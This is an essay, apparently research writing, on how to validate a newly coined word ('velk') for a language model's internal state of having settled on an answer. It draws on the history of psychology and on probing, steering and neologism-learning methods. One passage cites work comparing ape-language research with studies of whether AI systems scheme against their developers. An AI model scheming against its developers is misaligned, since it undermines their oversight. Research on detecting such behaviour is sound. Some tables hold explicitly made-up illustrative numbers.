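Velk's definition leaves open whether the state exists, so its coiners need to decide how much evidence would show that it does. Psychologists have faced the same problem for more than a century, having named many states that nobody can observe directly. Some of the names lasted, some turned out to be new words for something familiar, and at least one started a dispute that nobody ever settled.

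### Imageless thought

Around 1900, psychologists studied the mind largely by introspection, in which an observer describes what passes through their own mind during a task. Wilhelm Wundt, who founded the first psychological laboratory, at Leipzig, used the method sparingly. His observers might report only when a sensation began, or whether one tone was higher than another, and he did not study thought or memory in the laboratory. Oswald Külpe at Würzburg and Edward Titchener at Cornell, who had both worked with Wundt, dropped his restrictions and asked people to describe their own thinking.

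The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* recounts how, in 1901, two of Külpe's students, Mayer and Orth, had four people, including themselves, reply to a word and then report everything that had come to mind between hearing it and replying. Most psychologists then believed that thoughts consist of mental images, but these observers kept mentioning events that were neither images nor acts of will. Mayer, for example, heard "metre", answered "trochee", and noticed something in between that he couldn't describe further. The Würzburg psychologists called such events *Bewusstseinslagen*, roughly "states of consciousness". Reports of them then multiplied, and by 1907 most of what Würzburg observers found in their minds seemed to involve no images.

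Titchener ran similar experiments at Cornell, with himself and his graduate students as observers. They reported fleeting images and faint bodily sensations, as his theory predicted, but no imageless thought. He accused the Würzburg observers of the "stimulus error", describing what an experience is about instead of the experience itself. In his view, someone who looks at a table from an angle and reports seeing a rectangle makes this error, because the shape in the experience is a trapezium. He suggested that a *Bewusstseinslage* was really something like a slight feeling of muscular tension. People at the time noticed that each laboratory had found what its director expected.

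The two laboratories had no common check, and Titchener had a principled reason for refusing one. Critics had pointed out that people who glimpse a few letters often report letters that weren't there. In *The Schema of Introspection*, Titchener (1912) replied that such reports might be "fantastically wrong" about the letters and still describe the observer's experience accurately. He was right, but the letters were the only part of the experiment that both sides could inspect. Without them, either laboratory could always dismiss the other's observers as badly trained.

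An experiment from Titchener's own laboratory shows how much an outside check adds. In 1910 his student C. W. Perky asked people to imagine objects such as a banana on a screen while she secretly projected a faint patch of the right shape and colour. Nobody realised the image was real except when someone mishandled the projector, though some were surprised that their banana was upright. When Sydney Segal later repeated the experiment, her subjects noticed the patches until she had them relax first. Perky's result was less general than it looked, but Segal's laboratory could discover this because both experimenters knew what was on the screen.

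Some psychologists think the Würzburg school has been judged unfairly. *Introspection and the Würzburg School* disputes the usual view that introspection failed because it was subjective and flawed. Monson (1993), in *A Comment to Suspend the Introspection Controversy*, argues that the observers did agree about imageless thought, and that people in later studies report the same thing. If so, the reports may have been better than their reputation, and the dispute was partly over what to call what they described. That would make the case more worrying for anyone coining a word, because agreement among observers didn't settle what the word named. The dispute helped to discredit introspection in general, and John Watson used it as his main example in 1913 when he urged psychologists to study only behaviour.

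### Reports that misstate their causes

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson used experiments to check people's explanations of their own behaviour, and showed that these explanations can be wrong. They asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. In another experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, memorising them doubled the rate of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the word pairs, but they said they named Tide because it was the best-known brand or because their mothers used it.

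*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tests whether people know what caused a decision, which is different from observing the decision itself. This seems right, and it limits what the experiment shows about velk. It is easier for a model to say whether it has settled on an answer than why it settled. But velk is supposed to be the state that *keeps* the answer fixed, so a report of velk is partly a claim about causes, the kind of claim Nisbett and Wilson found people making up.

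### A new concept for every instrument

The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed a strict way to prevent disputes like the one over imageless thought. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) connects this view to his work with pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down. He had to invent new ways to measure pressure before he could say how high it was.

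Bridgman's main example was length. We measure a room with a ruler, the distance to the moon by timing light, and the distance to a remote star by longer chains of reasoning. He concluded that lengths measured in different ways are different concepts and that, strictly, each should have its own name. He allowed scientists to keep a single name if the methods agree wherever both can be used, but he regarded this as a convenience.

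If Külpe and Titchener had followed this rule, they would have had nothing to argue about. A *Bewusstseinslage* would have been whatever Würzburg observers reported under Würzburg instructions, and Cornell's results would have been about something else, so neither laboratory could have learned from the other. The same would happen with velk. Resampling with 20 continuations would define one concept, resampling with 100 another, and a probe a third. Researchers couldn't ask whether the probe detects velk correctly, because its results would be correct by definition.

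Bridgman's concession is still useful. A model that answers immediately has no chain of reasoning to resample from, so using a probe to find "velk" in such a model would extend the word beyond the range where anyone had compared probing with resampling.

### A network of laws

Psychologists wanted to study states, such as anxiety, that no single measurement fully defines. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of hunger. A researcher could define it as hours since an animal last ate, but an animal that has been running needs food sooner than one that has been asleep. A researcher who rejects the definition for that reason already means more by "hunger" than time without food. Cronbach and Meehl call such an attribute a construct, and describe how to show that a test measures one when there is no perfect standard to compare it with.

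In their invented example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) The scores can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation of what the test measures. But if someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also dislike failing. The claim then needs more evidence. The scores also correlate 0.45 with ratings of tenseness by fraternity brothers, 0.55 with how much painful shocks impair thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. They have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which matters as much as the other results because it counts against the ambition explanation.

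Cronbach and Meehl called the set of expected relations a *nomological network*. Trochim's *The Nomological Network* traces "nomological" to the Greek for "lawful". A construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and, directly or through them, to things people can observe. This resembles Lewis's method of defining a word by the role its referent plays, except that researchers expect to revise the network as results come in.

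A small network for velk could have four links. Suppose researchers have a candidate direction and record its projection at many points in a model's reasoning. The correlations in the table are made up.

| Link | What the network predicts | Correlation with the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of the question | Velk starts sooner on questions that the model can answer without writing any reasoning | 0.45 with the share of correct immediate answers |
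| Continuations | Where velk is present, resampled continuations agree on an answer | 0.70 with the share that agree |
| Late hints | Where velk is present, a misleading hint seldom changes the answer | −0.50 with how often the hint works |
| Language | Velk is as common in French as in English | 0.03 with whether the question is in French |

Results like these would support the claim that the projection measures velk. The last link serves the same purpose as social class in the anxiety example, by showing that the direction isn't just a marker of the language being used.

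A correlation can also be too high. Cronbach and Meehl say that older schoolchildren should do better on an intelligence test item, but that an item correlating 0.95 with age would be suspect. Similarly, some correlation between velk and position in the text is expected, because a model is more likely to have settled by sentence 30 than by sentence 3. A correlation of 0.95, however, would suggest that the direction tracks only position.

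The network is less helpful when a prediction fails. If hints work just as well where the projection is high, the direction may be wrong, the hints may be a poor test, or there may be no single state that does what velk is supposed to do. Cronbach and Meehl accept that one unexpected correlation can't show which part is at fault, so researchers can easily save a favourite construct by blaming the test. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack says that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to use such networks to quantify validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

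### Alexithymia and grit

The psychiatrist Peter Sifneos coined "alexithymia" in the early 1970s from Greek roots meaning "no words for feelings". He and his colleague John Nemiah had noticed that many patients with psychosomatic illnesses could hardly describe their emotions. These patients also seemed to have little fantasy life, and they talked about outward events in great detail. At first clinicians rated patients for alexithymia after an interview, so the results depended on the interviewer.

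Graeme Taylor, Michael Bagby and James Parker developed a questionnaire, the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, and in 1994 published the 20-item version that most researchers now use. Its three groups of items cover difficulty identifying feelings, difficulty describing them, and a habit of attending to outward events. The developers dropped items about daydreaming because they fitted poorly with the rest. The word "alexithymia" lost part of its original meaning because of how people answered the questions, though some researchers still think a poor fantasy life belongs in the concept.

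The scale also asks people to report that they are bad at reporting their feelings, so its developers compared it with ratings by interviewers and found a correlation of about 0.5. Depressed people tend to score high on the scale, which raised the worry that it might simply detect depression. In 2001 Luminet, Bagby and Taylor followed patients through treatment for depression. Their alexithymia scores fell as they recovered, but the patients who had scored highest at the start still tended to score highest at the end. This is some evidence that alexithymia is a separate trait, although it clearly overlaps with depression.

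"Grit" was already an English word when Angela Duckworth and her colleagues gave it a technical sense in 2007. They defined it as perseverance and passion for long-term goals, and wrote a questionnaire with one part about sustained effort and another about keeping the same interests. Cadets with high scores were more likely to complete the gruelling first summer at West Point. The word became popular with schools and the press within a few years.

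Psychologists already had a trait called conscientiousness, which includes being hard-working and disciplined. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 88 samples and almost 67,000 people, Marcus Credé, Michael Tynan and Peter Harms found a correlation of 0.84 between grit and conscientiousness after correcting for measurement error. The two therefore share about 71% of their variance (0.84 squared). Measurement error makes scores on two questionnaires correlate less strongly than the underlying traits do. If each questionnaire had a reliability of 0.80, a true correlation of 0.84 would show up as only 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.80), or 0.67, and the traits would look more distinct than they are. Credé and his colleagues also found little support for combining grit's two parts into one score, and thought that most of its usefulness probably came from the part about effort.

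The *jingle fallacy*, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, is assuming that two things are the same because they have the same name. The *jangle fallacy*, which Truman Kelley named in 1927, is assuming that two things differ because their names do. Grit is mostly a case of jangle, since it gave a new name to something very close to conscientiousness. It may also involve some jingle, if the sustained effort and steady interests it groups together are different traits. Psychologists can look for both mistakes with a multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between several traits, each measured in several ways.

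"Velk" could cover two different things if a model's answer is sometimes stable because the question is trivial and sometimes because the model has stopped considering alternatives. If velk always accompanies high confidence in the answer, the word may only be a new name for confidence. Coining a word doesn't prevent this renaming and may encourage it, because readers assume that someone who invents a word has found something new.

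### How thermometers improved without a standard

All of this seems circular. Researchers would have to compare an instrument's readings with the true amount of velk to find out whether it measures velk, and if they knew the true amount, they wouldn't need the instrument. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang discusses the same problem for temperature in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A thermometer's reading *y* depends on the temperature *x* through some function, *y = f(x)*. Someone has to know *x* independently to discover *f*, and nobody did before thermometers existed.

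Chang shows that scientists got around this gradually. They started with touch, which is enough to establish that liquid in a tube usually rises when things feel warmer. Such a tube, even without a scale, can rank objects from cold to hot. Scientists also found that the liquid reached nearly the same level each time they put the tube in melting ice, and likewise in boiling water, so they could use these as fixed points and divide the distance between them into equal degrees. But equal divisions are correct only if the liquid expands evenly, and mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at both fixed points disagreed in between.

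In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He reasoned that two good thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while thermometers filled with air agreed much more closely. The test ruled out types of thermometer that gave inconsistent readings, but it couldn't prove that air expands evenly. Lord Kelvin later defined temperature theoretically, and scientists used his definition to correct the air thermometer.

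People first trusted each new measure because it agreed with earlier judgments, then used it to correct those judgments. They trusted thermometers at first because the readings agreed with what their hands felt. But if someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to one hand and warm to the other, and we now trust the thermometer over the hands. Cronbach and Meehl describe the same pattern in intelligence testing. Psychologists kept Binet's early test because its scores matched teachers' opinions, but if a child scores 135 and three teachers call the child stupid, psychologists now look for an explanation of the teachers' opinions.

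Resampling can serve for velk as touch did for temperature, as a reasonable starting point with known faults. One fault is that a small number of continuations gives a noisy result. With the made-up cut-off of 19 in 20, a point where 90% of all possible continuations would give the same answer still has a 39% chance of reaching the cut-off in a sample of 20, so some points will count as settled by luck. Researchers could also adapt Regnault's test by training several probes on different sets of questions and checking whether they give the same reading for the same activation. If the readings differ, at least one of the probes isn't measuring velk.

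Sooner or later a probe and resampling will disagree, and researchers will need a reason to prefer one. Cronbach and Meehl's reason for preferring the thermometer to touch is that it made other observations more regular. Samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading, though they might feel quite different to the touch. In a made-up case, late hints change the answer at 0% to 30% of the points that resampling classifies as settled, depending on the topic, but at 4% to 8% of the points that a probe classifies as settled. The probe would then deserve more trust than resampling, even though resampling was used to train it. The history of temperature doesn't guarantee this result, because a single quantity turned out to be behind the feeling of heat, while there may be no single state behind a settled answer.

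### Borsboom's objection

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2004 that a network of correlations doesn't make a measure valid. Lin (2027) summarises their view in *From Prompts to Constructs*: a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in the thing being measured and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Correlations can be high without either condition holding. For example, weight correlates with height, but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height.

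This is a better account of what people mean when they say that an instrument measures something. It also explains why the made-up table above isn't proof, since every one of those correlations could appear if the projection responded to some other state that usually occurs along with velk. But the account is hard to apply because it sets a condition without offering a way to check it. Psychologists can seldom change one person's anxiety and nothing else, so they use correlations instead.

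Researchers who study models can intervene much more freely than psychologists can, but they have to choose the right intervention. Adding a direction *v* of length one to an activation *h* always raises the projection, since *(h + αv)·v = h·v + α* for any positive *α*, so the higher reading is not evidence that velk causes high readings. To test that, researchers would have to produce velk another way, perhaps by giving the model a reliable answer early on, and see whether the projection rises. Adding *v*, known as steering, instead tests whether the internal pattern affects behaviour. A direction that passed both tests would meet Borsboom's conditions more directly than most psychological measures have.

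### From people to language models

Psychologists usually compare people, whereas the velk correlations compare points in texts by a single model. Those points aren't independent. Lin warns against treating 1,000 answers from one model as though they came from 1,000 participants, and 200 settled points from ten questions likewise provide far less evidence than 200 independent observations. The results would also apply to only one version of one model, since an update can change how a model responds to the same prompt.

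Models also give unstable answers in ways that people rarely do. Lin describes a study in which GPT models seemed to have human-like moral preferences. Many of these preferences reversed when other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Some models agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. Lin uses the term "measurement phantom" for a pattern in outputs that researchers mistake for a psychological trait. Low reliability limits the correlations that any validation study can find. If a measure has a reliability of 0.40, its correlation with even a perfect criterion can't exceed √0.40, or about 0.63.

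High reliability isn't enough either, because a model may give the same answer to a questionnaire every time only because the questionnaire was in its training data. If a model agrees with "I worry about the future", the score may be stable and still correspond to nothing in the model. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) recommends building computational analogs of human constructs, which keep a construct's theoretical role without assuming that a model fills it as a person does. Lin also advises researchers to choose labels that avoid the jingle fallacy and to rename or refine any construct that fails its tests. A coined word avoids the fallacy from the start, but renaming or refining it is harder once other people have begun using it.

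Many AI researchers skip most of this work. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, which are standard tests of what language models can do. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured it, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

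*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines a practice closer to the search for velk, in which researchers calculate a geometric property of the numbers that represent texts, such as the distance between two texts, and call it "novelty" or "creativity". The paper calls this "measurement by renaming" and reports nearly identical calculations under different and sometimes contradictory names. It also gives a mathematical reason to doubt the results. If a model learns its representations only from unlabelled text, any rotation of the hidden factors fits the text equally well, so a given axis may mix the intended construct with topic, style or length. The proof relies on simplifying assumptions about how those factors are distributed, but the warning applies to any direction that someone finds first and names "velk" afterwards.

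Researchers who hope for a particular result can read too much into anecdotes, as the study of language in apes shows. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares that work with recent research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists taught apes to communicate with signs. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". The gorilla Koko was said to have learned over 1,000 and to have invented combinations for new objects. These apparent coinages especially impressed people because they suggested that the animals were combining words to say something new. But Washoe might have made one sign for the water and another for the bird, and a single anecdote can't rule that out.

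Herbert Terrace had hoped for the same result with his chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded every exchange between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs, was a jumbled series of requests for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues blame the field's failure partly on researchers who were too attached to their animals and selected the best stories, but mainly on the lack of a theory. Nobody had said in advance what the signing would look like if the apes were only doing whatever got them food.

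The equivalent for velk is to write down what a model would do if it had learned only that "velk" belongs near the end of an argument. Researchers would then have to count every use of the word, including uses at points where resampling shows the answer is still open. The person counting shouldn't know which points those are.

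## Finding a candidate state and attaching the word to it

The definition of "velk" describes what the state should do, but not where to look for it in the model or how the model could come to use the word. Researchers can find a state and then name it, train a word on examples and then ask what it means, or take an already coined word and look for a corresponding state.

### Starting from the state

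Researchers begin by labelling passages of reasoning as settled or unsettled. For velk, they resample ten endings from the end of a sentence and call the passage settled if at least nine give the same answer. This takes half as many endings as requiring 19 of 20 to agree, but is less reliable. If only 70% of all possible endings would agree, a passage has a 15% chance of being labelled settled, compared with less than 1% under the stricter rule. Researchers can separate the two groups more clearly by calling a passage unsettled only if six or fewer endings agree, and discarding passages where seven or eight do.

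*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) labelled real reasoning in a similar way. The researchers cut each chain after every sentence, made the model answer at once, and recorded how probable its answer was. They called a sentence "no-guess" if the probability was low, "mid-guess" if the model was confident of an answer it later dropped, and "final-guess" if it was confident of the answer it eventually gave. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, confidence tended to jump at a single sentence, with the largest rise typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came after 43–68% of the reasoning, depending on the task. In Google's Gemma-4-26B, it often came after only 13–23%.

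Altering a fifth of the numbers in the text after the jump left gpt-oss-20b's answer unchanged in 95% of runs. Altering a fifth of the numbers before the jump and deleting everything after it left the answer unchanged in 61%. This suggests that the later text has little effect on the answer, though the comparison is a little uneven because only the first test left the sound reasoning before the jump intact.

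Mid-guesses are especially useful as unsettled passages because the model is confident, and may write that way, even though it will end up with a different answer. If every unsettled passage were hesitant, the researchers might find a direction for confidence and call it velk. Scalena and colleagues also left out problems that the model got right without any reasoning, so their sample has few answers that are stable merely because the question is trivial. The people who coin "velk" have to decide whether to include such answers in their own sample.

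*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) offers a way to label passages without sampling. It computes the probability the model gives to each answer on a fixed list and looks for the point where the model's preference becomes stable. Like resampling, this method tracks the model's eventual answer, whether right or wrong. It suits yes-or-no questions better than the floor-tile problem, which has no short list of possible answers.

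Settled passages also differ from unsettled ones in ways unrelated to settling. They come later in the text, so each needs to be matched with an unsettled passage of about the same length, usually from another question. They may also come just before the model states an answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe placed just before the model mentions a possible answer may be detecting the upcoming mention instead of a decision. The upcoming mention was a strong rival explanation on some tasks, but on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, the final answer was the stronger signal. For velk, it would be safest to drop passages whose next sentence names an answer, or to include the same number of them in both groups.

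Researchers then choose where to read the activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used the last token of each text, at a layer about 44% of the way through the model. They picked that layer in advance, and it detected their concepts almost as well as the best of ten they tried. *We're talking past our models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, averages over a whole response instead. Averaging works for a style that runs through the response, but for velk it would include activations from before the answer was settled. The last token of the passage is the better choice because the label describes that point.

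*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) took activations from before the model had written any reasoning and used them to find a direction that indicates whether it would call a software tool. If a model settles some answers that early, its reasoning on those questions contains no passages where the answer is still unsettled.

The subtraction itself is simple. With *N* settled passages *s* and *M* unsettled passages *u*, the difference in means is

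*v = (1/N) Σ h(sᵢ) − (1/M) Σ h(uⱼ)*,

where *h* is the activation at the end of a passage. Fairly small samples are common, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses 50 texts of each kind. When matched negatives are unavailable, people often subtract the average of the whole dataset instead, according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025). Velk doesn't need this workaround, since resampling supplies both kinds of passage.

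Anything equally common in both groups cancels out. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an activation has only three entries. Settled passages average (2.0, 1.0, 5.0) and unsettled ones (0.5, 1.0, 3.0), so *v* is (1.5, 0, 2.0). Dividing *v* by its length, 2.5, gives a direction of length one, (0.6, 0, 0.8). The average settled passage then has a projection of 5.2 and the average unsettled passage 2.7. A new passage with the activation (1.7, 9.0, 4.5) has a projection of 4.62, which is closer to the settled average, and its large second entry has no effect. If the second entry indicates that the text is in English, the researchers want to ignore it. But if the third entry mostly reflects how long the text is, most of the difference they attribute to "velk" is a difference in text length.

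Averaging also tolerates some wrong labels. If a share *e* of the passages labelled settled are really unsettled, and a share *f* of those labelled unsettled are really settled, the subtraction gives *(1 − e − f)v*. As long as *e* and *f* add up to less than one, the vector is shorter but points the same way. This assumes the mislabelled passages are typical of their true kind, which borderline passages may not be.

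Other directions can separate the groups better than the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole family of them,

*w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹v*,

rescaled to length one. Here Σ is a matrix recording how much activations vary within each group, *I* is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researcher chooses. When λ is very large, *w* points the same way as *v*. When λ is small, *w* gives less weight to directions in which passages of the same kind already differ a lot, which usually makes it a better detector. Working with truthfulness and sentiment in three models, Sadeghi and Becker found that steering favoured directions closer to *v* than probing did, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

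The word "velk" should go with the difference in means, *v*, rather than with the best detector, because *v* is the average change in an activation when the state is present, while an ideal detector is an instrument for noticing the state. In easy cases the two directions are nearly the same, so the choice hardly matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares *v* with the direction from a trained classifier, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. The similarity was 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model but 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two groups overlapped more.

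A difference in means always exists, even between groups chosen by coin toss. Before naming anything, researchers should shuffle the labels, recompute the direction many times, and check that the real direction separates the two groups much better than the shuffled ones do on passages from new questions. They can then record the direction, the layer, the labelling rule and the model version, and use "velk", which is new to the model, to name the state behind the difference. The name may still mislead, as "evil" did for a direction that turned out to fit dread better.

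### Starting from examples

Neologism learning starts by adding a new token to the model's vocabulary. Hewitt and colleagues, who presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, had a strong model answer 700 varied questions three times each in a particular manner, such as flatteringly, which gave 2,100 training examples. After each question they added "Give me a … answer", with the new token in the gap. For contrast, they used the ordinary answers of Gemma-3-4B-IT, the model being taught the word.

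They froze every existing weight and adjusted only the new token's embedding, *e*, to solve

*min over e of E[L(x, y₊, y₋)]*,

where *x* is the prompt, *y₊* an answer in the desired manner, *y₋* an ordinary answer, *L* a penalty that training tries to reduce, and *E* the average over the examples. Their preferred penalty, called APO-up, is easiest to read if *r(y)* stands for how much training has raised the log-probability of an answer *y*:

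*L = −log σ(β[r(y₊) − r(y₋)]) − log σ(βr(y₊))*.

The first part of the penalty falls as the desired answer becomes more likely relative to the ordinary one. Training could lower it just by making the ordinary answer less likely, so the second part also rewards making the desired answer more likely. The constant β sets how sharply the penalty responds to these changes. When Hewitt and colleagues dropped the comparison with the ordinary answer and only made the desired answers more likely, the average result fell from 92% to 70%.

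These percentages show how much of the gap between ordinary behaviour and the examples a word closes:

*(score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of the examples − ordinary score)*.

Gemma's ordinary answers scored 1.6 out of 10 for flattery and the examples scored 8.5, so a word that raised Gemma's score to 8.5 would close 100% of the gap. A word that raised it above 8.5 would close more than 100%.

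Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what its new words meant, a step they call *self-verbalization*. They asked for synonyms and posed twelve open questions, such as what kind of responses the word describes. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the replies into one long description. Nobody had trained Gemma on any definition, so its replies could have been made up. To check them, the researchers replaced the trained word in the prompt with the synonym or description and measured the behaviour again, a test they call *plug-in evaluation*.

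| Behaviour in the examples | Trained word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The 83% for long descriptions doesn't show that Gemma understood its words that well. Gemini saw Gemma's full replies, which often displayed the behaviour as well as describing it, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this influenced some of the summaries. For wrong answers, the examples were factually wrong, but the description asked for random words, strings of characters and misspellings. It still closed 127% of the gap, because a string of random characters is also a wrong answer. Plug-in evaluation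 therefore shows whether two prompts have similar measured effects, but not whether they have them for the same reason.

Some of the synonyms look like leftovers from the words used to initialize the embeddings. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The embedding for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Training changed the effects of these words much more than it changed the model's definitions of them.

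People probably wouldn't expect the word "lack" to produce shorter answers, but it does. When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word trained on single-sentence answers, Gemma's output defined the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" second. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request for "a lack answer" cut the median from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never had the new token.

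Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, meaning a word that seems unrelated to people but has a similar effect on a model. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* adds that explicitly asking Gemma for a single sentence doesn't make it as terse as "lack" or the trained word does. The word reflected something in the examples that the researchers' label for them had left out. The effect in Gemini is weaker evidence that models in general share the concept, because Google trained both Gemma and Gemini, possibly on much of the same text.

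The method can also work for things that English has no word for. One of the trained words stood for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Prompts with the new word produced such an answer 67% of the time, compared with 28% for prompts with five examples instead. This is encouraging for velk, because a measurement picked out the examples and nobody had to describe what they had in common.

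#### A new word or a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning, which changes the model's own weights, is the usual way to teach a behaviour. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared it with training a new word on Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model. Training a word adjusted 4,096 numbers, while fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, adjusted about 3.4 million. For child-friendly answers, the word closed 69.2% of the gap between the original model's behaviour and the target, and fine-tuning closed 60.3%. For answers under 50 words, the word closed 95.5% of the gap. Fine-tuning closed 86.9% by the median, but its average was worse than with no training because the model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit.

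The comparison may have been unfair to fine-tuning, because Park and colleagues used the same training settings for both methods and didn't search for the best ones for fine-tuning. Giving the model the instructions that had produced the examples closed 94.8% and 85.7% of the gap, so neither method was necessary for behaviours with a good English description.

The better reason to train a word is that it leaves the model unchanged. If researchers have already found a candidate direction for velk, fine-tuning could move or destroy the state they want to name. Training a new token doesn't change what the model computes when that token is absent.

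### Teaching the model to write the word

Gemma could read its new words but not write them, because Hewitt and colleagues gave each new token an input embedding but no *output row*. To write a token, a model compares its final activation with the token's output row, which is another list of numbers, and a larger match makes the token more likely. Hewitt and colleagues originally hoped a machine might also use a new word to tell people something in return, which this method doesn't allow.

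Leaving out the output training has odd effects. In *We're talking past our models*, a Qwen model often took its new word for a typo, and the researchers had to write the start of its reply to get a definition. Park and colleagues did let their model write the new word but gave it no examples of doing so. When they asked about the child-friendly word, the model sometimes produced "mutexpoitary" or "poornessily", which they suspect were failed attempts to write the word.

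Getting a model to write a new word is not hard. In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026), a small model that handles images and text learned tokens for "wug" and "wugs", and in most of the examples shown it wrote the right one after a number such as "one" or "three". That cue was in the text, whereas the cue for "velk" has to be an internal state that the text may not show.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, come closer to what a reporting word needs. To tie unwanted behaviour to a token that users can't type, they trained the token's input and output rows and froze everything else. Each training pair had two answers to the same request, only one of which showed the behaviour. They asked the model to name the distinctive behaviour in an answer, say whether the new word applied, choose which of two answers had more of the behaviour, pick a change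 that would remove it, and describe it in a sentence. They also kept the older format, "Give me a … answer".

In a pilot study, Africa and Holmes tested whether two small models could recognise the behaviour in new answers under its new name, and whether their comparisons stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. Training only on the older format failed these tests in 11 of 12 cases, so a word that reliably changes behaviour can still be useless as a name. Training on the extra questions passed with every model and concept, apart from one run that just missed.

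Even with this training, the models recognised behaviours far better than they named them. In the main experiments, accuracy on recognition and comparison was between 93% and 100% for every word except those for harassment. When the models had to write the word themselves, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%. Their definitions were often poor too. Qwen's one-word definitions of a word for reckless sports advice included "risky" and "careless", but "imbalance" was the most common. OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly gave words like "entity" and "object", presumably because the embedding had started as a copy of "thing".

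The questions in that study were all about finished text. To teach a reporting word, researchers would need to stop the model during its own reasoning, ask whether it is in velk, and use resampling to determine the correct answer. They would need many passages that sound finished but aren't settled, and many that are settled but still sound hesitant. Otherwise the model could get nearly every training question right by judging the style. Labelled examples in a prompt can also teach a word, but the model doesn't retain it beyond that prompt.

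An output row works much like a probe at the model's last layer, since both measure how well an activation matches a list of numbers. If that layer contains no information about whether the answer is settled, changing the output row won't help. Training the input row may still help, because the word's presence in the question can change what the model computes. If training still fails on new questions, velk may exist in a middle layer but the model can't report it, or velk may not exist at all. Failed training alone isn't enough to determine which is true.

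### Starting from the word

Sometimes a word is coined before anyone has identified a state for it to name. For example, a user asks a model what it is like to finish a long calculation, and the model calls it "velk" or adopts that word from the user. Someone could test whether the word names anything as follows.

1. **Collect the uses.** Save every passage in which the word appears, with everything that came before it. Include the user's questions, which may have suggested the meaning, and similar passages in which the model didn't use the word.
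2. **Have the model sort new cases blind.** In fresh conversations, give it the word, a few of the original uses, and new passages in random order. Don't tell it how many should count or what anyone expects. In a separate test, give it the word alone, to see how much its spelling suggests.
3. **Measure agreement across runs.** Raw agreement is misleading when most passages go in one pile. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with *κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)*, where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance.
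4. **Look for a direction.** If the runs agree well, use the passages they agree on as the two groups for a difference in means, and test the result on passages that played no part in finding it.

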